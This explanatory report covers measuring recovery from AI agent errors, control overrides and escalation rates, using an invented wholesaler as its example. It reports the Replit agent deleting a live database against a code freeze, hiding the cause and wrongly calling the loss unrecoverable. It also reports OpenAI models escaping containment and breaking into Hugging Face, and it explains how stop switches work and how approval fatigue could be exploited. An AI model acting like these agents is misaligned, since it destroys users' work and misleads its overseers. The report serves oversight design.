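In July 2025, an AI agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, his community for software businesses. He was using Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin hadn't realised that Replit used a single database for testing and live data.

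The agent reported the problem before anyone knew the cause. PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool* reproduces its messages from the ninth day of the project. The agent wrote that the database appeared empty and that something must have happened since Lemkin last logged in. It confirmed that it had deleted the database without permission only when he asked.

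Lemkin had also ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. The agent kept making changes. SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so Lemkin had no stop control and could only tell the agent to stop.

The agent then told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and Lemkin's own post, reproduced by LatestLY, confirms that it worked. Replit (2025) had announced the feature two months earlier as "time travel" for its apps, and Neon, whose database technology Replit uses, described each checkpoint as containing both code and data. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback included database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained that the agent lacked access to the proper internal documents, according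 to TechTarget.

If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have recorded a recoverable loss as permanent. A company should therefore determine its recovery options from documentation and tests, and verify anything an agent says about them.

Masad replied publicly on July 20. NDTV reports that he promised an investigation, separate databases for development and live use, and a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. It says he also pointed to backups that users could restore with one click. Separate databases and the planning mode help prevent a deletion, and one-click backups make restoration faster, but none of these would help a user notice a deletion sooner. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. SaaStr's account gives no times for the deletion, the discovery or the rollback, so even this well-documented case doesn't provide a recovery time.

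### Twenty-six recovered and three lost

The wholesaler's 29 mismatches count as its known wrong actions for the invented month. Suppose it put 26 of them right, 12 by just correcting a ledger entry or resubmitting a refund and 14 by getting its money back. The other three were payments it could not recover.

| Recovery time | The 26 recovered | All 29 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median | 20 hours | 26 hours |
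| 75th percentile | 2 days | 4 days |
| 90th percentile | 8 days | Not recovered |
| Longest | 24 days | Not recovered |

Adding the three losses barely changes the median recovery time of 20 hours, because the median doesn't depend on how bad the worst half is. It does change the 90th percentile, because more than a tenth of the errors were never put right, so there is no length of time within which 90% of them were put right. A manager who sees only the median will think that errors cause the company a day's inconvenience.

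The wholesaler should report the unrecovered share next to the percentiles. The share is 3 of 29 by number, or 10%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 4% to 26%. It can be much larger by value. If the 29 errors put $31,000 at risk and the three lost payments came to $11,200, the company lost 36% of the money at risk. Errors that it is still trying to recover belong in a separate category until it succeeds or gives up.

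Better detection can make these figures look worse. Suppose a new audit in July finds five duplicate payments from April. Each has a recovery time of about three months, so July's median and percentiles rise even though the company has improved its controls. Grouping errors by the month in which they took effect puts the five in April instead. April's figures will then change retrospectively, and the company should note this in the report. Errors that nobody has found have no recovery time, and the wholesaler's checker was estimated to miss about seven a month.

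### Recovery in software operations

Software teams have measured recovery for years, most often with definitions from DORA, a research programme at Google. DORA's change fail rate is the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, such as a rollback or an urgent fix. Its failed deployment recovery time is how long a team takes to recover from one of those deployments. An outage with another cause, such as a power cut, doesn't count. The wholesaler could likewise exclude the bank's own failures from its agent's figures.

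In DORA's 2024 survey, the best-performing group of teams had a change fail rate of 5% and recovered in less than an hour. In the weakest group, 40% of deployments failed and recovery took between a week and a month. The two middle groups both recovered within a day, with fail rates of 20% and 10%. Fast recovery therefore doesn't imply few failures, so a company needs to measure both.

The wholesaler's closest equivalent to a change fail rate is its share of wrong actions, which was 29 out of 9,700, or 0.3%. This doesn't show that its agent is better than a software team with a change fail rate of 5%, because one deployment can contain hundreds of changes. A broken website prompts complaints within minutes, whereas a supplier who receives a duplicate payment may say nothing. A software team can also usually restore the previous version, but the wholesaler has no equivalent way to recover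 money that has left its account. Both rates omit faults that nobody notices, as did the share of reversed pull requests in the study by He and colleagues.

### Stopping an agent within 35 seconds

Fast detection is of little use if the system then fails to stop the action. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring flagged within 15 minutes that a model in training had reached the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic stop didn't work. The job ran for about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

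*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central stop system that OpenAI introduced in November. Each research job has an identifier, and the software that runs a model checks that the job still has permission each time it requests output. After a stop order, the job loses access to model output within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the software reuses recent permission checks to handle the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, every request is denied. That is the safer default, but a similar design at the wholesaler would halt all the agent's work during an outage.

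CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds begin only when the order to stop arrives, after someone or something has detected the problem and decided to intervene. OpenAI hasn't published independent test results or a count of how often it has used the system, so the figure is a stated maximum that outsiders can't yet compare with measured stopping times.

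The wholesaler's agent makes about 63 proposals per working hour, so it would make fewer than one proposal in 35 seconds but about 156 in two and a half hours. A time limit on the decision to stop would therefore help the wholesaler more than reducing the 35 seconds to zero. OpenAI expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The wholesaler's agent would make about 31 proposals in that time.

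### Why recovery has to be rehearsed

A company that has never restored a backup doesn't know whether it can. The copy may be incomplete, the password may have changed, or the only person who knows the procedure may be on holiday. Hsu and colleagues include testing in their definition of the highest level of autonomy, at which an agent acts without approval at the time. When such an agent can't continue, the system must fall back to a "defined and tested safe state".

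Developers can test detection by replaying past incidents. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test escaped their sandbox and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its improved monitoring. Business Today reports that the alert came about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well the monitoring would catch a new incident, since OpenAI already knew about this one when it made the improvements. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a harder test, in which teams of its strongest models continually try to escape the current containment.

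The wholesaler could run a drill every three months in a copy of its systems, with a duplicate payment and an altered supplier record planted among ordinary work. Staff shouldn't know the dates in advance, and some drills should fall outside office hours. An observer would record when someone notices each error, when the last action leaves the system, and when the records are correct again. Someone should then compare the restored records with the originals, because a restore can finish quickly and still lose a day's invoices.

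The time of the last action matters because work can continue after a stop. Suppose a clerk presses the stop button at 14:00 and the agent makes its last proposal 20 seconds later. Twelve payments are already waiting in a file that separate software sends to the bank at 14:30. If nobody removes them, the time to stop is 30 minutes, and the wholesaler needs a button that also holds the file.

A drill can show whether the clerk on duty knows whom to call at the bank, whether anyone answers at that hour, and which details the bank needs before it will attempt a recall, but not whether a stranger would return a mistaken payment.

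## When do repeated overrides mean that people are avoiding the controls?

A control override is a person's decision to set aside a rule, a block or an approval step. If a reviewer at the wholesaler lowers a payment from $4,180 to $3,971 and then approves it, the approval step has worked, and the log should show a changed proposal. If the reviewer approves new bank details without making the required phone call, the log should show a control override. A company that counted both as overrides couldn't tell whether a rise in overrides meant that its reviewers were reading more closely or skipping checks.

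| Override | Example at the wholesaler | What to log besides the person, time and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Standing permission | A clerk tells the software to stop asking about refunds to one customer | Scope, expiry date, every action that ran under it |
| Raised limit | A manager lifts the $100 refund cap to $500 for a busy week | Old and new limits, date the old one returned |
| Skipped step | A reviewer approves new bank details without phoning the supplier | The step and the values approved |
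| Emergency access | A technician takes administrator rights to pay wages during an outage | Start and end of the access, actions taken, who checked them afterwards |
| Shared account | Two clerks use one login, so one can approve the other's requests | Device and location of each login |

The company should report how many actions the overrides covered as well as how many overrides there were, because a skipped phone call affects one payment while a standing permission may let 300 refunds through. It should also give every standing permission an expiry date, or the permission will stay in force after the busy week is over or the clerk has left.

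### Standing permissions in Claude Code

Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of its coding agent had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a permission prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were broad. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. Allowing an interpreter is nearly as permissive as allowing every command, since a script can contain any code.

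Sixty-two percent of users had used bypass mode, which skips the prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

These figures don't show that 62% of users were avoiding the controls. A single click on "don't ask again" for a harmless command counts as much as months in bypass mode. A few heavy users could also account for most of the sessions in bypass mode. Anthropic doesn't report what was at risk in those sessions, and a developer working on a disposable test machine has little to protect.

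Still, when about half of all users write the same kind of exception, individual carelessness is unlikely to be the cause. The interviews in Vorwerck's article suggest that the prompts were the problem. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, hated approving them, but the company considered skipping permissions too dangerous to allow. One engineer at Gusto wanted the speed of bypass mode, yet he still verifies each call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. A company can check whether its own users make this distinction by counting overrides separately for each risk tier. Many overrides in the low tier and almost none in the high tier would suggest impatience with needless prompts, while the opposite pattern would be much more worrying.

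Counting the standing permissions in users' settings can also mislead, because some of them may have no effect at the time. For example, Claude Code's auto mode ignores rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, but it leaves them in the settings file, and they apply again when the user switches modes.

### Which rule, which person and how many chances

Suppose 12 reviewers at the wholesaler make 60 control overrides in the invented month. Dividing by opportunities, meaning the number of times each rule applied, gives a different picture from the raw counts:

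| Rule | Times it applied | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attach a delivery note to the invoice | 400 | 36 | 9.0% |
| Phone the supplier about new bank details | 60 | 12 | 20.0% |
| All others | 1,500 | 12 | 0.8% |

The delivery-note rule has the most overrides in total, but reviewers are more than twice as likely to skip the phone call, which protects against a far more expensive mistake.

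The wholesaler should also group the overrides by person, agent, risk tier and time of day. If most of the skipped calls fall after 5 p.m., the suppliers' offices may be closed. If nearly all the missing delivery notes involve one agent, that agent may not be retrieving them.

Grouping overrides by rule often explains many of them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff in the hospitals of the Mayo Clinic, an American health system. Eleven of them produced nearly half of all overrides. One of the 11, which warned that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection, had become much more frequent in April 2023.

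The investigators found no fault in the alert's logic. The rise in overrides came around the time the hospitals stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, and most came from one site. Bedside nurses there considered the alert outside their job. Their view was reasonable, because the alert was originally meant to give infection-control staff a list of cases to follow up. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending it only to those staff, without interrupting anyone. A manager who had started by ranking the nurses would have blamed them for an alert that was sent to the wrong people.

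Ranking people by their number of overrides is especially unreliable when some people see far more alerts than others. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined 4,120 warnings about prescriptions for patients with poor kidney function. Of the 584 prescribers who triggered a warning, 40 triggered almost half of them. These 40 averaged more than 40 warnings each over three years, compared with about 4 for everyone else. They also overrode a larger share, 90.5% compared with an average of 70%, but that difference is small next to the tenfold difference in the number of warnings.

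### Fifteen overrides by one reviewer

Suppose the wholesaler's 12 reviewers have similar caseloads, so the average is 5 overrides each, and one of them made 15. If overrides happened independently and at the same rate for everyone, the number per reviewer would roughly follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. With a mean of *m*, the chance of exactly *k* overrides is:

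P(*k*) = e^(−*m*) · *m*^*k* ÷ *k*!

With *m* = 5, the probabilities of 15 and every higher number add up to about 0.02%, or one in 4,400. That figure would be right if the wholesaler had chosen this reviewer before looking at the data, but it looked at all 12 and picked the one with the highest number. The probability that at least one of the 12 would reach 15 is 1 − (1 − 0.000226)^12, or about 0.3%, so chance is still a poor explanation.

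The same correction applies to the other groupings. With 12 reviewers, 30 rules and 8 working hours, there are 50 groups to test. If the wholesaler investigated every group whose count had less than a 5% probability of occurring by chance, it would expect to investigate two or three groups even if nothing unusual was happening.

A chance of 0.3% is only evidence that at least one of the model's assumptions is wrong, not the probability that the reviewer is innocent. Two of those assumptions could easily fail for harmless reasons.

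Overrides may not be independent. Suppose 9 of the reviewer's 15 overrides concern invoices for one delivery, and the supplier never issued a delivery note for it. Those nine have the same cause, so it is fairer to count them as one event. The reviewer then has 7 events and the team has 52, a mean of 4.3 per reviewer. With that mean, a given reviewer would have 7 or more events about 15% of the time by chance.

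The caseloads may also differ. The other 11 reviewers averaged 4.1 overrides. If this reviewer handled three times as many invoices as each of them, we would expect about 12 overrides, and 15 would be unremarkable.

A reviewer with an ordinary number of overrides may still be avoiding the controls. If all 12 reviewers skipped the phone call equally often, none of them would stand out. Counts can also mislead when people share a login, because 15 overrides by three people would look like the work of one person.

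People who override more often don't necessarily make worse decisions either. Cho and colleagues checked 289 overrides against patients' records. They judged 28.4% of the overrides by the 25 most frequent overriders appropriate, compared with 31.6% of those by 10 others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 10 others still overrode 79% of their warnings, so the study didn't compare frequent overriders with people who usually complied. But the results suggest that retraining only the most frequent overriders would miss many inappropriate overrides.

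### What hospitals learned from prescribing alerts

Hospitals have an unusually long record of overrides because their prescribing software warns doctors about possible allergies, drug interactions and wrong doses, but usually lets them continue. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Researchers compared overrides with patients' records and clinical guidelines, and judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study. For allergy alerts, the share was at least 63% in every study that measured it, while for drug interactions it ranged from 0% to 95%. A high override rate can therefore accompany good decisions or dangerous ones.

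A more recent study, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, found an even higher rate. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, and 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was life-threatening. Severity made almost no difference to how often they overrode the alerts, which is a bad sign for the alerts even if the individual overrides were sound.

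Physicians are right to override many of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The sample came from 20 drugs whose alerts physicians frequently overrode, so the share of relevant alerts is probably higher in general. A doctor who overrode every alert in such a sample without reading it would be right about 93% of the time but would miss every relevant one.

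Repetition seems to matter more than the amount of work. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed more than 1.5 million alerts shown to 112 primary care clinicians. About a quarter of the reminders about recommended care and a third of the drug alerts were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already seen the alert for the same patient that year.

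| Later alerts that clinicians overrode | Drug alerts | Care reminders |
|---|---:|---:|
| After overriding the first one | 99.9% | 87.9% |
| After accepting the first one | 58.4% | 51.9% |

In the data from Ancker and colleagues, clinicians who overrode a drug alert once almost never changed their minds. This could be habit or consistent judgment, because a patient who has tolerated a drug before will probably tolerate it again. The researchers didn't review the individual decisions, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

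The researchers found that clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for every five-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients or visits made no clear difference. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* reports a similar effect in a newer trial, where each extra alert during a visit roughly halved the odds that a clinician would act on the recommendation.

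Ancker and colleagues also looked for a gradual loss of attention to six new reminders. Acceptance dropped steadily for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because more patients had already received the vaccine elsewhere. The study compared whole months, so it doesn't rule out approval fatigue within a single long session.

The easiest improvement for the wholesaler may be to have the software save earlier answers. If it prompts for a delivery note each time someone reopens the same invoice, one decision can appear in the log as four overrides. The software should prompt again only if the invoice or the supplier's record has changed, and it should count repeated overrides separately.

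### How banks track overrides of credit scores

A bank that uses credit scores sets a cut-off, and applicants who score below it don't normally get a loan. Bankers call it a low-side override when a lender approves someone below the cut-off, and a high-side override when a lender refuses someone above it. Only the low-side override bypasses a protection. A high-side override is closer to a reviewer rejecting an agent's proposal, so the wholesaler should not count such rejections as control overrides.

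*Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the examination manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, treats a high volume of overrides as equivalent to having no cut-off score. Examiners look at the number and type of overrides, whether managers read the reports, how the overridden loans perform, and whether the overrides have weakened the bank's loans overall. The FDIC accepts that overrides may rise temporarily for good reasons, such as when staff are getting used to a new scoring system. The wholesaler should likewise expect some extra overrides after it introduces a new agent or rule.

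According to the San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process*, frequent overrides suggest a mismatch between the scoring system and the bank's own credit policy, so supervisors don't assume that the lender is at fault. The document also warns that inconsistent overrides could lead to unlawful discrimination. A company therefore has reason to check who benefits from overrides. If reviewers waive the refund cap for some customers and enforce it for others in the same position, the company can't detect the unfairness from the override rate alone.

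These practices are useful to borrow, but they aren't rules for AI agents. A 1997 bulletin from another US supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also told banks to review how their overrides performed. The agencies rescinded the bulletin in April 2026, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the new guidance explicitly excludes agentic AI.

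FICO, a company that sells credit scores, recommends in *Model Management Best Practices* giving every override a reason code and avoiding codes such as "general" or "miscellaneous". The hospital data support this advice. In the study by Cho and colleagues, 58 of 180 overrides (32%) were appropriate when the prescriber's reason was that the patient had tolerated the drug before. When the reason was "other", only 7 of 47 (15%) were. A rising share of "other" is therefore worth investigating even if the total number of overrides stays the same. But a specific reason doesn't prove that an override was appropriate, since two-thirds of the overrides in the first group were inappropriate.

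Banks have an advantage over hospitals because they eventually learn which borrowers default. The wholesaler can learn something similar by checking what happened after each override. Suppose an accountant examines the 36 payments that went through without a delivery note and finds that one was for goods that never arrived. The error rate is 2.8%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 0.5% to 14%. That interval is too wide to tell whether skipping the note is safe, so the wholesaler would need to audit several months of overrides, as well as payments that did have a note.

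### Is the control wrong, the workload impossible or the person evading it?

If the control is wrong, many people should be overriding it often and for good reasons. The wholesaler can give a sample of overrides to a colleague who doesn't know who made them, and ask whether each action was correct and whether the skipped step would have added anything. If the colleague finds that the warehouse had confirmed nearly all of the goods by other means, the rule requires the wrong document. The wholesaler could then accept the warehouse's confirmation for a random half of invoices and see whether errors increase.

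To find out whether the workload is impossible, the wholesaler can start by adding up the time its required checks take. Suppose 25 payments arrive two hours before the bank's deadline, and each takes six minutes to check. One reviewer can check only 20 in that time, so at least five payments will either go unchecked or miss the deadline. If possible, the wholesaler can also add a second reviewer on randomly chosen afternoons. If there are fewer overrides on those afternoons, the workload was at least part of the cause.

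But workload may not be the reason a busy person overrides often. Ancker and colleagues found no clear link between overrides and the number of patients, and AHRQ PSNet's *The effect of provider characteristics on the responses to medication-related decision support* summarises a study in which physicians with fewer patient visits were more likely to ignore alerts.

A person who is evading the controls is likely to keep doing so when given new work. To test this, the wholesaler can assign similar cases to reviewers at random for a few weeks. If colleagues make the required calls and this reviewer still doesn't, neither the rule nor the cases explain the difference. Poor training still might, so someone should ask the reviewer before accusing them. Overrides are more suspicious if they favour one supplier, follow a colleague's rejection or use someone else's login. The wholesaler should then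 check the payments with the supplier, using contact details that the reviewer didn't provide.

One person's overrides can have several causes. Suppose the 15 consist of the nine missing delivery notes, two uses of emergency access during an outage, and four skipped phone calls about the same supplier's bank details. The missing notes point to a faulty rule, and the reviewer used emergency access as intended. The four skipped calls need investigating today, although four overrides alone would never have made this reviewer stand out.

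### Why punishing overrides can hide them

If a company punishes or forbids overrides, its staff may get the same result in ways it doesn't record. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied a large European bank whose loan officers couldn't override an automatic rejection but could change the information about the applicant and request a new score. They received bonuses for the volume of loans they made, regardless of whether the customers repaid.

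The officers requested 442,255 scores for 242,011 applications, an average of 1.83 each. The number of attempts jumped for applicants who had just missed the cut-off. When the bank tightened its cut-off in January 2009, the jump moved to the new cut-off. In one case, an application with recorded debts of €23,000 failed. The officer changed the debts to €10,000 and the monthly income from €1,900 to €1,950, and the application passed. The officer then entered debts of €19,000, saw the application fail again, went back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

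Some repeated attempts were probably honest corrections, but the defaults suggest that many weren't. After allowing for differences between loans, customers and officers, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of attempts was associated with a 10–15% higher default rate. Defaults were also higher when officers made their attempts in quick succession. The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt, so they would have shown an override rate of zero. The earlier attempts remained only in a risk management system that the bank rarely used.

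The bonuses gave these officers a strong motive that the wholesaler's reviewers may not have. But people also avoid controls just because the controls exhaust them. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of studies on patient monitoring, reports that hospital staff in some cases deliberately disabled or avoided alarms after earlier experience of unsustainable fatigue. Users of coding agents can avoid controls even more easily. Claude Code's auto mode will never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, but a user can leave auto mode or run the command personally. Commands that the user runs personally do not appear in the agent's log.

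Suppose the wholesaler's manager announces that staff who override frequently will lose their bonus, and recorded overrides fall from 60 to 20 the next month. That month, payments that staff enter by hand on the bank's website rise from 5 to 45. Overrides and manual payments still total 65, but 45 of them now bypass every control on the agent. The wholesaler can find these payments by matching the bank statement to the agent's log. It should also keep every version of a proposal, so that it can find invoices that someone kept editing until they passed a check.

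It would be better to make recorded overrides easy and unrecorded ones difficult. A reviewer with a good reason should be able to choose it from a short list and continue, and a colleague should check all high-tier overrides the next day. For a change of bank details, the colleague should check before any money goes out. Discipline should depend on what the person did and whether they concealed it, because penalties based on the number of recorded overrides fall hardest on people who record theirs honestly.

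## How many actions should be sent to a person?

The escalation rate is the share of proposals that a company sends to a reviewer. In the wholesaler's invented month, it was 17.8% overall (1,780 of 10,000), with 4.5% in the low tier, 67.1% in the medium tier and 93.3% in the high tier. Sending more proposals to a person creates more chances to catch a mistake, but every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. If reviewers tire quickly enough, sending them more proposals can let more mistakes through.

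### A simulated reviewer who tires

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this trade-off with 125 actions by a coding agent, many chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked, so 83 were too dangerous to run unchecked.

Other people might label the actions differently. Turan had AI models label the same actions while playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict compliance reviewer. The pragmatic persona labeled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labeled 45 safe. Agreement across the personas was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). No people took part, so we don't know how far human reviewers would agree. Still, a company should decide how much risk it accepts before it measures how well anyone detects "risky" actions.

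In the simulation, an automatic check gives each action a risk score, and every action at or above a threshold goes to a reviewer. A dangerous action gets through if its score is too low or if the reviewer misses it. The reviewer's chance of catching it depends on the number of earlier reviews, *ℓ*:

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

Here *C* is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 catches every dangerous action in the first 50 reviews. The share caught then falls by two percentage points with each further review, reaching 20% after 90 reviews.

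| Capacity (reviews) | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that pass at that rate | Dangerous actions that pass if everything is escalated |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the last row, about 18 of the 83 dangerous actions pass at the safest rate, compared with about 32 when the reviewer sees everything. Suppose the reviewer is past capacity and ten dangerous requests are still to come. If one extra review lowers the chance of catching each of them by two percentage points, the reviewer will catch 0.2 fewer on average. The extra review is worthwhile only if it has a better than 20% chance of catching a dangerous request.

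Turan assumed this fatigue curve and didn't measure it. With a capacity of 125 or more, reviewing everything would be the safest policy under the same formula. The formula also leaves out rest breaks. The wholesaler's two reviewers would each handle about 40 requests a day, so if they had a capacity of 50 and recovered overnight, they would never tire. A fresh reviewer in the simulation makes no mistakes, whereas the wholesaler's reviewers missed 70% of the planted errors. The simulation shows that an escalation rate can be too high, but a company can't use it to work out what its own rate should be.

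It also suggests that an attacker could get past an approval process by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones and waiting for the reviewer to tire. With a capacity of 25 and a policy that escalates 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. If the policy escalates only 26% of them, the attack doesn't start to work until there are about 100. A fraudster could try this on the wholesaler by sending dozens of small invoices before a forged one, so a sudden surge of requests from one supplier should trigger an alert.

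### How to measure the curve

Turan proposes a study that would fit the curve to data from real reviewers and have people label the actions. To separate fatigue from other causes, researchers could randomly assign reviewers to 30, 60 or 120 requests a day, plant errors at random positions, and give half of each group regular breaks.

Existing data suggest that people may catch fewer problems as they review more actions. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions. Over a longer period, *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers of code written by agents approved 30.5% of it in their early reviews and 36.6% in later ones, and asked for changes less often. But this could also be because the agents improved or the reviewers learned which objections were worth raising. To choose an escalation rate, a company needs to know the catch rate at each level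 of workload, which neither result provides.

### What a reviewer costs

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* puts human oversight at 70–75% of the variable costs of running a bank's customer-service agent. Tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, often make up 20–25%. At the midpoints of these ranges, halving the cost of oversight would cut variable costs by about 36%, compared with about 11% for halving the price of tokens.

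McKinsey cites its own analysis and doesn't say how many banks it covers. The percentages also leave out fixed costs, such as infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent. Oversight can take a large share of the cost simply because tokens are cheap. In McKinsey's illustration of opening a bank account, two to four teams of people oversee the agents, but the total cost per customer falls from $50–150 to $10–30.

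Surveys give little information about how much review companies do. IDC, a market research firm, found that 24% of organisations already had AI agents in production in finance, according to Cyprus Mail. Depending on the task, 70–74% of finance and accounting respondents either reviewed only exceptions or kept people involved in most decisions. Because these figures combine the two arrangements, they could include both a company that reviews 2% of its agent's actions and one that reviews 80%.

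### Should a $150 refund need approval?

A company can decide type by type, by comparing what a review saves with what it costs. Approval is worth requiring if:

*e* × *h* × *H* > *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f* × *d*

Here *e* is the share of proposals that are wrong, *h* is the catch rate, *H* is the harm from an error that gets through, *c* is the cost of a review, *f* is the false alarm rate, and *d* is the cost of stopping a sound proposal. *H* is lower when the company can undo the error.

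Suppose the wholesaler's agent proposes 300 refunds a month for damaged goods, each of about $150, and all of them now need approval:

| Quantity | Invented value | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| Error rate, *e* | 2% | 4 errors in an audit of 200 proposals |
| Catch rate, *h* | 30% | Planted tests |
| Harm per error, *H* | $90 | Half of the $150 is recovered from later orders, and each error takes $15 of staff time |
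| Cost of a review, *c* | $2 | 4 minutes at $30 an hour |
| False alarm rate, *f* | 0.6% | Second check of rejected requests |
| Cost of a false alarm, *d* | $10 | Delay and a call from the customer |

A review saves an average of 0.02 × 0.30 × $90 = $0.54 and costs about $2.06. Running these refunds automatically would free 20 hours of reviewers' time a month and let through about two more errors.

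The estimates are uncertain, so the wholesaler should check whether the answer still holds with less favourable ones. The 95% Wilson intervals run from 0.8% to 5.0% for the error rate and from 18% to 45% for the catch rate. Even at the upper end of both, a review would save only about as much as it costs, so the case for running these refunds automatically is fairly strong. For a change of bank details with an error rate of 0.5%, an unrecoverable loss of $12,000 and the same catch rate, a review saves $18, well above the $5 cost of a ten-minute check.

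The rule needs two limits because an average can obscure a rare but disastrous loss. First, no action should run automatically if a single error could cause an irreversible loss that the company can't afford, even if the formula would allow it. Second, the company should cap the total value of actions that can run before anyone would notice a fault. At about 15 of these refunds per working day, a faulty price list could cost $2,250 by the next morning's audit. With a cap of $1,000 a day, any refunds beyond that amount would go to a reviewer.

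Actions of the same type can also differ in whether they can be undone. The wholesaler can recover a mistaken refund from a regular customer's next order, but not from someone who has closed their account. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing in the permission prompt whether an action can be undone, and the wholesaler's software could use the same information to send a person only the refunds it couldn't recover.

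After the move, the wholesaler should keep auditing a random sample, because approval becomes worthwhile again if the error rate rises above about 7.6% and the catch rate stays the same. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) found that a measured error rate can shift when the people scoring the agent change, because some score more strictly than others. If a new accountant takes over the audit, both accountants should score some of the same refunds before anyone concludes that the agent has changed. A small sample can also miss errors. In one month the paper's measured rate of critical failures was 0.0%, but this was based on only 35 recordings, so the true rate could have been as high as about 8%.

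### Sending only the doubtful cases

Some types of action are too risky to run automatically and too common to review in full. A company can then send a person only the cases where the agent is least confident. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, give a formula for the reliability of the combined system:

*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *a*ₕ

In this formula, *c* is the share of cases that run automatically, *a* is the share of those that are right, and *a*ₕ is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. The company uses one set of cases to find the cheapest confidence threshold that meets its target, then tests that threshold on cases it hasn't used before. The threshold passes only if the lower end of the confidence interval meets the target.

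Chatrath and colleagues tested this on 750 audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%, but to reach a target of 76%, 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases needed review, compared with 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5 probably needed less review because its stated confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. A company that compared the two models on accuracy alone would miss a large difference in staff costs.

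The result depends on an assumed success rate for the reviewers, so the method also includes calculating the lowest rate at which the policy still passes. Suppose the wholesaler automatically runs the 70% of invoices with the highest confidence, 98% of those are right, and the target is 97%. Reviewers would have to get at least 94.7% of the remaining invoices right. From the planted tests and the second check of rejections, the wholesaler estimated that about 94.0% of its reviewers' decisions were right, so the policy would narrowly fail. The low-confidence invoices are probably also harder than average. If reviewers tire as in Turan's simulation, their success rate changes with the number of cases they get, so the wholesaler would have to measure it at the new workload.

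### When the measures become targets

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Reviewers judged on speed, for example, can meet the target by approving everything unread. Adding an accuracy target wouldn't help much. The wholesaler estimated that about 133 of its 1,692 decided requests were wrong, so a reviewer who approved all of them would be right about 92% of the time.

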